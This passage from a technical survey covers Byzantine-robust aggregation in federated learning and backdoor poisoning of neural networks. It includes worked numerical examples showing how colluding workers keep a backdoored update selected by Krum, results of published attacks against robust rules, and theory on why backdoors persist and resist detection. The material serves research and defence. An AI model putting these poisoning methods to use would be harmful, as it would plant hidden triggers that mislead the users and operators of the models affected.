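Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that no rule can fully prevent this if it ignores which worker sent which vector in earlier rounds. Krum, the medians, the trimmed mean and Bulyan all ignore this history. For any such rule, there is a strongly convex problem on which the loss stays above its minimum by on the order of (f/n) · σ²/μ, however long training continues. Here σ² is the variance of a whole honest gradient and μ is the curvature of the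 loss.

Two cases with 100 workers and one parameter w illustrate the reason.

- Ninety honest workers send w, and ten attackers send w − 3. The best model is w = 0.
- All the workers are honest, but rare examples in the data make each of them send w − 3 in a tenth of the rounds, at random, and w in the rest. The true gradient is w − 0.3, and the best model is w = 0.3.

In both cases the server receives about 90 copies of w and ten of w − 3 in each round. Attackers with a few spare workers can also imitate the random variation in these numbers. A rule that uses only the current vectors must therefore give the same answer in both cases, and the safest answer is halfway, at w = 0.15.

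A server that records which worker sent each gradient can tell the two cases apart. In the first, the same ten workers send w − 3 in every round. In the second, each worker's average over 100 rounds at a fixed w is usually within 0.1 of w − 0.3. This method does not work in the earlier example of heterogeneous data, because honest workers with unusual data also send unusual gradients in every round.

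Memory helps only if the same workers stay Byzantine. If attackers can corrupt a different group in each round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance so that attackers cannot keep changing identities. Registration does not help when a phone in federated learning takes part only once in a thousand rounds, because it then has almost no recent history to use.

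### Worker momentum and centred clipping

Worker momentum supplies this memory without requiring the server to keep records. Each worker sends

mₜ = (1 − β) · gₜ + β · mₜ₋₁,

where gₜ is its latest gradient and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, the result is roughly an average of the last ten gradients. If the model changes slowly, the variance of honest workers' vectors falls to 1/19 of its former value and their standard deviation to 0.23σ. A false shift of 1σ in every round does not average out. It is now more than four standard deviations from the honest mean, and an attacker who wants to stay within one standard deviation can shift by only 0.23σ.

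For homogeneous data, Karimireddy and colleagues prove how fast training converges with worker momentum and a suitable robust rule. Ignoring constants, the squared gradient after T rounds is at most of the order of

√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + f/n) ).

If ten of 100 workers are attackers, the factor in the second brackets is 0.11, compared with 0.01 without attackers. Training therefore needs about 11 times as many rounds for the same accuracy. Adding workers does not help much if the Byzantine share stays the same.

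Karimireddy and colleagues also proposed a new rule, centred clipping. The server starts from a guess v, normally the previous round's aggregate, and computes

v + (1/n) · Σ (Vᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖Vᵢ − v‖).

Each worker pulls the guess v towards its own vector with a strength of at most τ. In the example with seven workers, suppose v = 1.0, τ = 0.5 and both attackers send −10. The honest workers' pulls are −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4, and each attacker's pull is capped at −0.5. The pulls sum to −0.9, so the output is 1.0 − 0.9/7, or about 0.87.

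Centred clipping behaves like a robust rule against distant vectors, but like the plain average against false vectors within τ, which it dilutes with all the honest ones. This dilution worked best against the small shift. Centred clipping needs only one pass through the updates and is compatible with secure aggregation.

The proven guarantee is much weaker than the experimental results. It applies when at most 10% of workers are Byzantine, and it bounds the squared error by 4,000 · (f/n) times the expected squared distance between honest vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to reduce the constant 4,000. In their tests, 25 workers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, with five attackers for the small shift and 11 for inner-product manipulation. The small shift considerably reduced the accuracy of every robust rule without momentum. Adding momentum generally improved all of them,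 and centred clipping with momentum came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

Yue and colleagues later tested centred clipping against an attack that estimates the honest workers' momentum and sends vectors at an angle to it, for example at right angles. These vectors pull the model sideways instead of directly backwards. Centred clipping failed completely on all three of their data sets.

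### How many clients an attacker can control

All these experiments give the attacker between 5% and nearly half of the workers. Shejwalkar and colleagues object that such shares would be too expensive to obtain. An attacker would have to buy devices at about $25 each and modify them, rent a botnet, or compromise a popular app, and then avoid detection while the operator keeps changing the software. They put the practical limit at about one client in 10,000 for attackers who manipulate updates, and one in 1,000 for those who only tamper with data. For an app with a billion users, one in 10,000 would mean 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million at $25 each. They add that the engineers needed to run such an attack could instead use their access to steal passwords or spread ransomware. An attacker with a tenth or more of the clients, such as an insider at the app's developer, could probably also control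 the server, which the standard threat model rules out.

They tested the small shift, the attacks fitted to known rules, and a stronger attack of their own, in which compromised clients train the model to increase its loss, then scale the update to do as much harm as the rule allows. Against Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and a simple cap on the length of each update, no attack lowered accuracy by more than 1% at realistic shares of compromised clients. Even with 1% of clients compromised, accuracy fell by less than 1% in most settings. They also trained for 5,000 rounds with one client in 1,000 compromised to see whether a bias would slowly build up. Accuracy was unaffected under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than 5% under the length cap.

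These results are compatible with those of Baruch and colleagues. If the server samples 50 clients per round and 1% of clients are compromised, a round includes 0.5 attackers on average. A shift of 1σ then moves a plain average by 0.01σ, compared with 0.2σ when a fifth of the workers attack. False vectors also have fewer similar vectors nearby to improve their Krum scores.

The evidence for plain averaging is less consistent. The introduction of the paper by Shejwalkar and colleagues gives the loss of 10 percentage points on handwritten characters mentioned earlier, but its results section gives a loss of about 2 points. The practical limits on attackers are judgements about cost, based on surveys and discussions with engineers rather than counts of compromised clients in real systems.

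The argument also assumes that the operator already prevents mass registration of fake accounts. It does not cover small groups, because a single corrupt member among 20 hospitals or banks is 5% of the workers, the share at which Krum lost a third of its accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider a corrupt member unlikely in such groups, because these institutions sign contracts, maintain their software professionally and face criminal liability.

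### Newer rules and optimisers

In *SpectralKrum*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to use the history of training to make honest updates easier to recognise. The server keeps the last 50 aggregates and finds the main directions in which they vary. It then runs Krum on the part of each update that lies in those directions, discards updates with an unusually large remainder and averages the rest.

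They tested it on CIFAR-10 with very heterogeneous data. The server sampled ten of 100 clients in each round, and two were attackers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over all training rounds. In the small-shift column, the attackers sent the honest mean minus a multiple of the spread. In the last column, the attackers estimated the main directions themselves and hid most of their false update within those directions.

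| Rule | No attack | Small shift | Attack hidden in the main directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 57.8 | 56.4 | 39.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2 | 51.8 | 45.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7 | 50.8 | 51.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 48.0 | 45.4 | 35.7 |
| SpectralKrum | 44.5 | 48.7 | 49.7 |
| Bulyan | 39.0 | 41.5 | 40.8 |
| Krum | 26.8 | 26.4 | 26.4 |

Tripathi and colleagues report that SpectralKrum did not help against the small shift. The false vectors vary in the same directions as honest ones, so their remainders are not unusual. In the last column, SpectralKrum did much better than the geometric median but no better than Multi-Krum, which took 8 milliseconds per round compared with 1,312 for SpectralKrum.

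The small differences in the table mean little, because SpectralKrum and Bulyan both scored higher under attack than without one. Bulyan also had only 10 clients, and it needs 11 to tolerate two attackers. Krum's score barely dropped under attack, but only because it was already low without one.

In tests with 30 clients, Yue and colleagues found that no rule was best against every attack, so they let the server run several rules and choose among them. In one version, the server tests each rule's output on 100 reference examples and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Averaged over the attacks, the drop in accuracy stayed well below 10% even when 30% to 50% of clients were malicious. On CIFAR-10, this took 1.33 seconds per round, compared with 0.30 for Krum. The same paper presented a new attack that did 5–15% more damage than earlier ones.

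Another approach changes what the server does after aggregation. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) combines worker momentum and a robust rule with Muon, an optimiser that has worked well for large language models. An optimiser turns gradients into steps, and Muon does this by replacing the momentum for each weight matrix with a matrix whose singular values are all equal. The step therefore has a fixed size and does not favour the directions in which the gradient is largest.

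Their theorem has the usual error floor from heterogeneous data, which momentum cannot remove. The guarantee is also loose, because in the worst case it ensures only that the average gradient falls to about twice the typical disagreement between honest workers, with both measured in the norm that suits Muon.

In the main experiment, 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, trained an image classifier on very heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data. The server used bucketing and the geometric median. Under an attack that adapted to the training, Muon reached 74.0% accuracy, and the next best optimiser reached 41.3%. Much of this gap comes from Muon's faster learning rather than resistance to attack. When Malinovsky and colleagues started Muon and a simpler optimiser from the same trained model, two attacks reduced Muon's accuracy by only 0.8 and 1.9 percentage points less than the simpler optimiser's. The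 0.8-point difference could be due to chance.

They also compared the geometric median with plain averaging, using bucketing for both. Under mild attacks, averaging did as well or better, as Baruch and colleagues had found. But when the attacker could test four false vectors against the geometric median in each round and send the most damaging, accuracy with averaging fell from 88.7% to 10.0%, the level of random guessing, while accuracy with the geometric median fell from 88.1% to 36.5%.

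The damage was also uneven across classes, which overall accuracy does not show. Under the adaptive attack in the main experiment, Muon's average accuracy over the ten classes fell from 88.0% to 74.0%, but its accuracy on the worst class fell from 72.4% to 25.1%.

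## Why a convergence guarantee does not exclude a backdoor

Average accuracy over ten classes can remain fairly high even if accuracy on one class collapses. A convergence guarantee also concerns an average, the expected loss over the data distribution, which may not include the inputs a backdoor attacker targets.

### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A convergence guarantee limits the gradient of the honest workers' average loss or, for some simple models, the loss itself.
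2. Inputs that contain the trigger have little or no weight in this average.
3. A large model can fit the honest data and also give the attacker's answer on inputs that contain the trigger.
4. Some models therefore satisfy the guarantee and contain a backdoor.

In CIFAR-10, for example, only 21 of the 50,000 training images show striped cars. Suppose a backdoor raises the cross-entropy loss on each of them by 5, which can mean that the model's probability for the label "car" falls from nearly 100% to below 1%. The average loss then rises by 0.0021. If the trigger is an artificial pattern that no honest worker has in its data, the average does not change. Whether a model can fit both clean and triggered inputs depends on its size and on the data.

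A guarantee against Byzantine workers also covers a worker that is planting a backdoor, because a Byzantine worker can send any vector. But the guarantee is only that the gradient of the honest loss will be small, and the attacker is not trying to prevent that. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025), a theoretical paper on how well robustly trained models perform on new data, similarly describes backdoors as special cases of Byzantine failures and data poisoning. It leaves them to future work because the attacker's goal and the way to measure success are different.

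The conclusion is only that a backdoor is compatible with the guarantee. To install one, an attacker must also get the necessary updates past the aggregation rule and keep honest training from undoing them.

### A backdoor that Krum selects

Adding one parameter to the example with seven workers shows how this can happen. Suppose a model adds up evidence for a label, with one weight for an ordinary feature and another for the trigger. The trigger feature is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the value of its feature, so if no honest input contains the trigger, every honest gradient for the trigger weight is 0. The honest workers send (0.7, 0), (0.9, 0), (1.0, 0), (1.1, 0) and (1.4, 0).

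Both attackers send (1.02, 0.05), the honest mean with a small addition on the trigger. Krum scores each vector by its squared distances to its three nearest neighbours.

- For an attacker's vector, these distances are 0 to its copy, 0.0029 to (1.0, 0) and 0.0089 to (1.1, 0), so it scores 0.0118.
- The best honest vector is (1.0, 0). Its distances are 0.0029 to each attacker's vector and 0.01 to (0.9, 0), so it scores 0.0158.

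Krum therefore outputs (1.02, 0.05). Its ordinary coordinate is closer to the honest mean than that of any update an honest worker sent. The attackers do not need to know the mean exactly, because Krum would select their update for any common value between 0.9 and 1.1 except exactly 1.0, which produces a tie.

The same thing can happen in every later round, because Krum uses only the distances between vectors, which stay the same if all the vectors shift by the same amount. Near the minimum of the honest loss, the honest gradients for the ordinary weight might be −0.32, −0.12, −0.02, 0.08 and 0.38, with a mean of 0. If the attackers send (0, 0.05), Krum selects their vector again. The ordinary weight stays at its best value and the trigger weight keeps moving.

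With a step size of 0.1, the trigger weight moves by 0.005 per round, or 1.0 in 200 rounds, in the direction the attackers choose. The honest loss is unaffected because the trigger weight multiplies a feature that is always 0 in honest data. A change of 1.0 may not be enough to alter the model's answer if the evidence for the correct label is usually strong, but the attackers can continue for 2,000 rounds and move the weight by 10.

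Both standard guarantees permit this. The squared error in each round is 0.0025, or 0.047 times the honest variance. When n = 7 and f = 2, no rule can have a robustness coefficient below 2/3 (the universal lower bound given by Bareilles and colleagues), so even the best possible guarantee of this kind would allow a squared error 14 times as large. The older condition of Blanchard and colleagues requires the output to have a large enough inner product with the true gradient. Here the true gradient is (1.02, 0), so the trigger coordinate contributes nothing to the inner product, whatever its value.

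The errors add up over many rounds because honest gradients do not correct them. When false updates push an ordinary parameter away from its best value, the honest loss rises and honest gradients push the parameter back. Convergence proofs rely on this correction. The honest loss does not change with the trigger weight, so the proofs do not limit how far that weight can drift.

### How large a shift can hide

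Krum stops selecting the attackers' vector when its trigger value exceeds about 0.117, which is half the honest standard deviation in the ordinary coordinate. Above that value, (1.0, 0) has the lowest score. Worker momentum reduces the spread among honest workers, which lowers the limit to about 0.027 with β = 0.9. The attackers can stay below this limit by sending 0.02 instead of 0.05, but they then need 500 rounds rather than 200 to move the weight by 1.0.

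Zhang, Su and Sun (2022), in *Dim-Krum*, give a more general account of how the honest spread conceals a backdoor. They assume that honest values in a coordinate follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that a backdoored value has the same random variation plus a shift Δ. They then calculate the probability that the backdoored value is closer to the honest mean than an honest value is:

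2 · Φ(Δ/(√2·σ)) · Φ(−Δ/(√2·σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 50% with no shift, 46% for a shift of 0.5σ, 36% for 1σ and 3% for 3σ. Colluding attackers can leave out the random variation, as they did in the example. For a shift of 0.5σ, this raises the probability to 62%.

Krum compares whole vectors, but Zhang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the probability of error for comparisons over any set of coordinates. Suppose a model has a million parameters with equal spread σ, and a backdoor shifts 100 of them by 5σ each. The limit is 64% if the server compares all the coordinates and 0.2% if it compares only the 100 affected ones, but the server does not know in advance which ones those are.

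Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors shift the parameters of text classifiers less than those of image classifiers, relative to the spread among honest updates. When they compared all the coordinates, the backdoored text updates were closer to their neighbours than a typical client's update was.

The example shows that Krum can select a backdoored update, but not that it always will. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks in federated learning, found Krum reliable against attackers who took part in many rounds, but not against a single round of scaled-up updates that were close together.

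### Rules that block the example

Other rules respond very differently to the same seven vectors.

| Rule | Trigger value in the output | Rounds to move the weight by 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.050 | 200 |
| Geometric median | about 0.042 | about 240 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 5 | 0.020 | 500 |
| Plain average | 0.014 | 700 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0 | never |
| Trimmed mean, b = 2 | 0 | never |

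Plain averaging moves the trigger weight 3.5 times more slowly than Krum because it averages the attackers' two values with five zeros from honest workers. But averaging doesn't limit the size of the vectors, so the attackers could move the weight as fast as under Krum by sending 0.175 instead of 0.05.

The coordinate-wise median blocks the attack because five of the seven trigger values are 0. The trimmed mean blocks it by discarding both false values. In any coordinate where all honest workers send exactly the same value, both rules return that value, however many rounds the attackers have.

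Honest workers' gradients rarely agree exactly in a neural network, because the same parameters serve many features. Workers may also add random noise to their updates for privacy. Suppose the honest trigger gradients are −0.10, −0.04, 0, 0.05 and 0.09, which have a mean and median of 0. If the two attackers each send 0.2, the median of the seven values is 0.05, and the trigger weight moves as fast as it did under Krum. The honest values will change in the next round, but two high false values always move the median from the third honest value to the fourth, so the errors favour the attackers on average and do not cancel.

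### When honest data contain the trigger

The trigger may also occur in honest data with the correct labels. Honest gradients then oppose the backdoor, and more strongly the further it has progressed. In the simplest case, the honest gradient for the trigger weight is h · v, where v is the weight's distance from its best value and h depends on how often the trigger occurs. Suppose this pull is the same for every honest worker. The attackers can still add 0.05 to the honest mean and have Krum select their vector, but the weight stops moving when the two forces balance, at

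v = 0.05/h.

The weight can move by at most 0.1 if h = 0.5, 1.0 if h = 0.05, and 5 if h = 0.01. Correctly labelled examples therefore limit a backdoor but do not necessarily prevent it, and the limit is loose for rare triggers.

Many training programs use weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero, including a trigger weight that honest data never use. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) trained their models with a weight decay of 10⁻⁴ in *Attack of the Tails*. In the example, weight decay of that strength would let the attackers raise the trigger weight to 500 before it stopped them.

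Wang and colleagues also tested whether correctly labeled examples held by honest clients weaken a backdoor. Their backdoors respond to unusual inputs, such as photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which the attacker wants the model to label as trucks. The attack became less effective in all five tasks as the honest clients' share of these inputs grew, but it was still relatively strong when honest clients held half of them.

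### Why backdoors fade

After the attackers leave, only the honest pull on the trigger weight remains. In the example with a step size of 0.1, the weight shrinks by a fraction 0.1 · h per round. It halves in about 140 rounds if h = 0.05 and in about 690 if h = 0.01, and it does not shrink at all if h = 0.

In experiments, some backdoors fade gradually and others persist for a long time. After the single-round attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, accuracy on the backdoor inputs declined gradually. Their backdoor for green cars worked less well than the one for cars in front of striped walls. They suggest that honest updates are more likely to overwrite the green-car backdoor because green cars are closer to what honest clients have in their data.

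*Neurotoxin* (2022) explains why backdoors fade by considering one that depends on a single weight. If honest training also uses that weight, any later round may change it enough to erase the backdoor, so the probability that the backdoor survives falls with every round. If each round had a 1% chance of erasing it, the backdoor would have about a 50% chance of lasting 69 rounds.

Some honest data can help preserve a backdoor. *Chameleon* (2023) measured how long a backdoor lasted when particular types of images were removed from honest clients' data. Images it calls interferers produced gradients that conflicted with the backdoor and erased it quickly. Other images, called facilitators, prolonged the backdoor, so it faded sooner when they were removed.

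An attacker can use these findings to choose parameters and triggers that honest training hardly affects. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attack that optimises the trigger during training and separates the backdoor from the main task. The malicious clients left after the first 400 rounds. Older backdoors, including one made with Neurotoxin, declined gradually, but the new one remained stable for more than 1,000 rounds. An operator therefore cannot rely on further honest training to remove a backdoor, even if the attackers were present only briefly.

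### Excess capacity

The remaining premise is that a model can fit the honest data and the backdoor at the same time. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) turns this into a theorem about when backdoors are possible. In its setting, a learner chooses a classifier from some class H, such as all linear classifiers. An attacker adds a trigger to some training inputs and gives them the wrong label. The trigger must not change the correct label of an ordinary input.

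Their main quantity is memorization capacity. Suppose there are k separate sets of inputs, and for every way of assigning labels to these sets, H contains a classifier that

- gives each set its assigned label, and
- agrees with the correct classifier on ordinary data with probability 1.

The memorization capacity is the largest k for which this is possible. It measures how many extra, unrelated facts the classifier can store without making mistakes on ordinary data.

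For a backdoor, the relevant sets consist of inputs to which the attacker has added a trigger. Manoj and Blum prove that a successful attack exists if the capacity for such sets is at least 1, and that none exists if it is 0. The number of poisoned examples that the attacker needs is of the order of

(VC(H) + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where VC(H) is a standard measure of how flexible the class is, δ is the probability that the attack fails, and ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail. The number of clean examples does not appear in this expression. The poisoned share can therefore be tiny if the training set is large.

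If a linear classifier's inputs have d coordinates but ordinary data vary in only s directions, the capacity is at least d − s. In the example with a trigger weight, ordinary data vary only in the ordinary feature, so d = 2, s = 1 and there is room for at least one backdoor. If images with 3,072 pixel values varied in only 100 directions, there would be room for at least 2,972. When d is large enough compared with s, a randomly chosen direction works as a trigger with high probability, so the attacker may not need to know which directions ordinary data vary in.

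The capacity is zero if ordinary data fill a whole convex region and the classifier is a flat boundary through the origin. Any other boundary would misclassify some ordinary inputs, so a backdoor would reduce accuracy. But data that cover the whole input space do not always prevent a backdoor. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the correct label changes twice along that interval, and the learned classifier's label may change up to six times. Manoj and Blum show that the capacity is then at least 2, because each backdoor uses two extra changes to give a different label at a point that ordinary data hit with probability zero.

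When the capacity is at least 1, the backdoored classifier makes no errors on clean data, and both it and the clean classifier reach the exact minimum of the honest loss. A rule guaranteed to reach that minimum could therefore still produce the backdoored classifier.

The theorem assumes that there are only two labels, that some classifier in H labels all ordinary data correctly, and that the learner accepts any classifier that makes the fewest training errors. A neural network trained by gradient descent does not search for arbitrary minimisers, so it may fail to learn a backdoor even when it has the capacity to. The theorem's attacker also poisons data rather than sending false updates. In practice, network size seems to matter as the theory suggests. Wang and colleagues found backdoors easier to plant in wider versions of their networks, but the narrower versions were less accurate on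 the main task.

Stricter requirements on the classifier can sometimes expose poisoned data. Manoj and Blum consider linear classifiers that must separate the two classes by a wide margin. If the trigger is shorter than the margin and the training set contains enough poisoned examples, no permitted classifier can fit all the data, and the remaining training loss is a sign that something is wrong.

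They also prove a result for adversarial training, in which the learner minimises the loss on the worst triggered version of each example. With enough data, the learner either obtains a classifier that resists every permitted trigger or rejects the training set as corrupt. The learner must know the set of possible triggers and be able to carry out this minimisation, which may take too much computation. A further obstacle in federated learning is that the server does not see the training examples.

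### From adversarial examples to backdoors

Adversarial examples are inputs changed slightly so that a finished model, which the attacker does not alter, gives the wrong answer. A backdoor attack does alter the model. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model vulnerable to adversarial examples also has a backdoored version close to it.

Let D be a set of ordinary inputs and E a set of inputs that the attacker wants the model to misclassify. The theorem concerns a fully connected network, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the layer before it. It makes three assumptions:

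- Each neuron outputs either zero or its positive input (the ReLU function), and each layer's weight matrix has norm at most 1.
- For every input in E, a change of length less than ε makes the network give the attacker's label.
- In some layer, the vectors of values that enter the layer for all inputs in D and E are linearly independent.

The attacker can then change the weights of that layer alone, so that the network gives exactly the same outputs on D and the attacker's labels on E. The norm of the change is at most

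ε · √|E| / ρ,

where |E| is the number of inputs in E and ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of entering values. If |E| = 100, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 10, the change is at most 0.1.

The proof solves a system of linear equations. For each ordinary input, the changed layer must produce the same values as before. For each input in E, it must produce the values that the original layer would have produced for the adversarial version of that input. The later layers are unchanged, so they give the inputs in E the attacker's label. Linear independence ensures that the system has a solution, and the smallest solution gives the bound.

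The proof also gives a lower limit on the change. This limit grows as the values entering the layer for an input in E get closer to those for an ordinary input. Wang and colleagues therefore argue for choosing unusual inputs, because a backdoor for them requires a smaller change.

They conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples, which remains unsolved. However, linear independence is a strong assumption, because it requires the layer to receive at least as many values as there are inputs in D and E together. For the CIFAR-10 training set, that means more than 50,000, while the fully connected layers in the network that Wang and colleagues attacked receive 512. The proof also relies mainly on this assumption, which lets the layer produce any chosen values for any of the inputs, so a backdoor exists as long as some input leads to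 the attacker's label. Adversarial examples are needed only to show that the change to the layer can be small. The theorem also does not show that an attacker can make this change by sending updates through a robust rule.

### How hard a backdoor is to detect

An operator might accept that a backdoor can enter and try to find it in the finished model. This could be difficult. Wang and colleagues prove that, even if the defender has a reference function g that always gives the correct output, deciding whether the trained network f differs from g on any input is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time.

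The proof turns a logical formula into a network. The formula has m clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold. For each clause, a small group of neurons outputs a number between 0 and 1, which is 1 if the clause is satisfied. The final neuron adds up these m numbers, subtracts m − 1, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network gives a non-zero output for some input only if the formula can be satisfied. A method that could always tell whether a network differs from the zero function could therefore also tell whether such a formula can be satisfied, which is a famously hard problem in logic.

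NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that backdoors in ordinary networks are hard to find. A network built from a difficult formula may have little in common with one trained on photographs. In practice, defenders also have to tell a backdoor from ordinary mistakes. Every real classifier makes some, so finding an input it gets wrong does not show that it has a backdoor.

The other result concerns defenders who search by following gradients. Two networks can have the same outputs and gradients everywhere except in a tiny region of the input space, so a search that starts at a random point has almost no chance of finding the difference. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with inputs distributed uniformly over a cube and a region where the average coordinate is at least 1/2. By symmetry, that region contains half of all inputs, not the exponentially small share they claim.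 A threshold of 3/4 repairs the example. With 3,072 coordinates, as in a CIFAR-10 image, the region then has a probability of at most e⁻³⁸⁴, or about 10⁻¹⁶⁷.

Cryptographers have obtained stronger results for particular networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes a construction by Goldwasser and colleagues in which no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one, even with full access to its parameters. The result assumes that a certain statistical problem is hard to solve. It applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, so it does not cover ordinary pre-trained models.

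*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends undetectability to deep networks whose first layer is a random matrix that compresses the input. For any input, whoever plants the backdoor can find a different one that the network treats the same way. Up to a certain strength, the backdoor leaves no statistical trace in the model. Stronger versions leave a trace, but the experiments suggest that it may be impractical to find, though the paper does not prove this. Both constructions assume an attacker who prepares a model's weights, which is more control than a single worker has when its updates are combined with those of others.

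Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove that no statistical test can detect backdoors from all possible attackers without some information about them, unless the set of possible inputs is very small. This limit holds regardless of computing time. A detector therefore has to assume something about the attack, for example that the trigger is small or that the backdoor gives every triggered input the same label. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still succeed in specific situations, as several published methods have.

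## Backdoor attacks tested against robust aggregation

In the example with seven workers, two attackers who knew the honest mean moved a trigger weight in a two-parameter model under Krum without disturbing the main task. Since 2018, several groups have tried to plant backdoors in neural networks trained with robust rules, usually with attackers who know less. The outcome depends on the rule, but even more on whether the attacker designed the update to get past a robust rule.

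### The first tests of Krum

When the server averages updates, an attacker's main difficulty is that the other clients' updates dilute the malicious one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues overcame this by multiplying their backdoored update by 100. Krum removes the difficulty because the update it selects becomes the whole step. The attacker only has to get the malicious update selected, and Krum's selection favors short updates.

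Suppose training is nearly finished, so that honest updates are mostly noise, each with length s and pointing in unrelated directions. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 2s², but the squared distance from an honest update to a vector near zero is only about s². A backdoored model that differs very little from the current one therefore gets about half the score of an honest worker's model, and Krum selects it because it picks the lowest score.

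Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested a backdoor attack against Krum on their word-prediction task, using a single round with 1,000 participants. The attacker trained a backdoored model close to the current one and submitted it for every participant it controlled. Krum selected this model with very high probability even when the attacker controlled a tiny fraction of the participants. Because the test covered only one round, it measured which model Krum selected, not the quality of a model trained with Krum from start to finish. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that Multi-Krum is similarly vulnerable, because an attacker can enlarge its update to make up for the averaging.

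*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, from the same year, followed training over many rounds. Ten workers, one of them an attacker, drew their data from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing and footwear. The attacker wanted the model to label one particular sandal as a sneaker. This is targeted misclassification, not a backdoor, but the attacker has to get past the aggregation rule in the same way.

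In the simplest version, the attacker trained only on the sandal and doubled the resulting update. Krum chose this update in 34 of 40 rounds, whereas a random choice would have picked it in about four. The model's accuracy on ordinary pictures collapsed because the model learned nothing from honest data in most rounds. Any operator who tested the model would have noticed the drop.

In a second version, the attacker also trained on ordinary pictures and kept its update close to the honest ones. Krum selected the attacker's update in 26 of 40 rounds, and the model mislabelled the sandal but classified other pictures well.

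The coordinate-wise median gave the opposite results. With the simple attack, this time without doubling, the model had a confidence of almost 0.9 in the wrong label in 11 of 14 rounds, and its accuracy on other pictures stayed high. The paper attributes the attack's success to the median's use of information from every worker. The more careful attack, which had worked well against Krum, failed.

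### Small shifts that carry a backdoor

In 2019, Baruch and colleagues tested a backdoor attack against several robust aggregation rules. Their small-shift attack on accuracy moved every parameter by at least one standard deviation. For the backdoor, the attackers kept each shift within a fifth of a standard deviation and searched that range for parameters that would make the model produce the wrong label.

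The trigger was a bright square of 5 by 5 pixels in the upper left corner of an image, and the attackers wanted the model to assign every image with this square to class 0. They controlled 12 of 51 workers, all of which drew data from the same distribution. Twelve is the largest number of attackers that Bulyan can tolerate among 51 workers, and it is well within the limits of Krum and the trimmed mean. The results, in per cent, were:

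| Rule | CIFAR-10, main-task accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack success | MNIST, main-task accuracy | MNIST, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, no attack | 59.6 | – | 96.1 | – |
| Average | 59.1 | 7.3 | 96.0 | 36.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 55.6 | 80.7 | 95.3 | 100 |
| Bulyan | 51.9 | 84.3 | 95.3 | 99.9 |
| Krum | 52.5 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 100 |

The backdoor succeeded against all three robust rules but largely failed against plain averaging. The 7.3% on CIFAR-10 does not indicate even a weak backdoor, because a classifier that misclassifies 40% of images will assign some of them to class 0 anyway.

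As in the attack on accuracy, dilution explains much of the difference. Krum passes on the full shift of up to 0.2 standard deviations, while averaging reduces it to about 0.05.

The ranking reversed in another MNIST experiment, where Baruch and colleagues strengthened the attack by allowing shifts of up to one standard deviation and giving the backdoor more weight in the attackers' training. With averaging, the attack success rate was then 100% and main-task accuracy was 95.6%. Main-task accuracy was lower with the other rules. Averaging diluted the larger shift to about 0.24 standard deviations, which was still slightly more than Krum had passed on in the first experiment. Averaging had therefore resisted the first attack only because that attack was too weak to work after dilution.

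Averaging also failed to stop an easier attack in the same study, in which the attackers wanted the model to give a single training image a wrong label. The model gave that label more than 95% of the time. With averaging, main-task accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on MNIST and 1.2 points on CIFAR-10.

The pixel-pattern attack was harder to hide on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, because main-task accuracy fell by 4.0 points with the trimmed mean, 7.1 with Krum and 7.7 with Bulyan. Baruch and colleagues think such a drop is unlikely to raise suspicion when the server is training for a new task and has no expected accuracy to compare against. An operator who had trained a similar model before might well notice it. The network was also weak by later standards, and Baruch and colleagues suggest that it had too little capacity to learn the backdoor without losing accuracy on the main task.

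### Backdoors for rare inputs

In 2020, Wang and colleagues called attacks on inputs that honest workers seldom have "edge-case backdoors". They call a set of labelled examples a p-edge-case set if every input in it has probability at most p under the distribution of ordinary data, for some small p. They exclude inputs with probability zero because a defender can recognise them more easily.

Besides the Southwest Airlines planes mentioned earlier, the attackers used handwritten sevens from old Swedish church records, labelled as ones, and favourable tweets about the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos, labelled as negative, in other tasks. Few users would encounter such a backdoor, but those who did might belong to the same small group, such as people with unusual handwriting.

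Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of attacker on a photograph classifier trained by 200 clients and a tweet classifier trained by 1,948. The server sampled ten clients in each round. An attacker took part in every tenth round, so about 1% of all updates were malicious.

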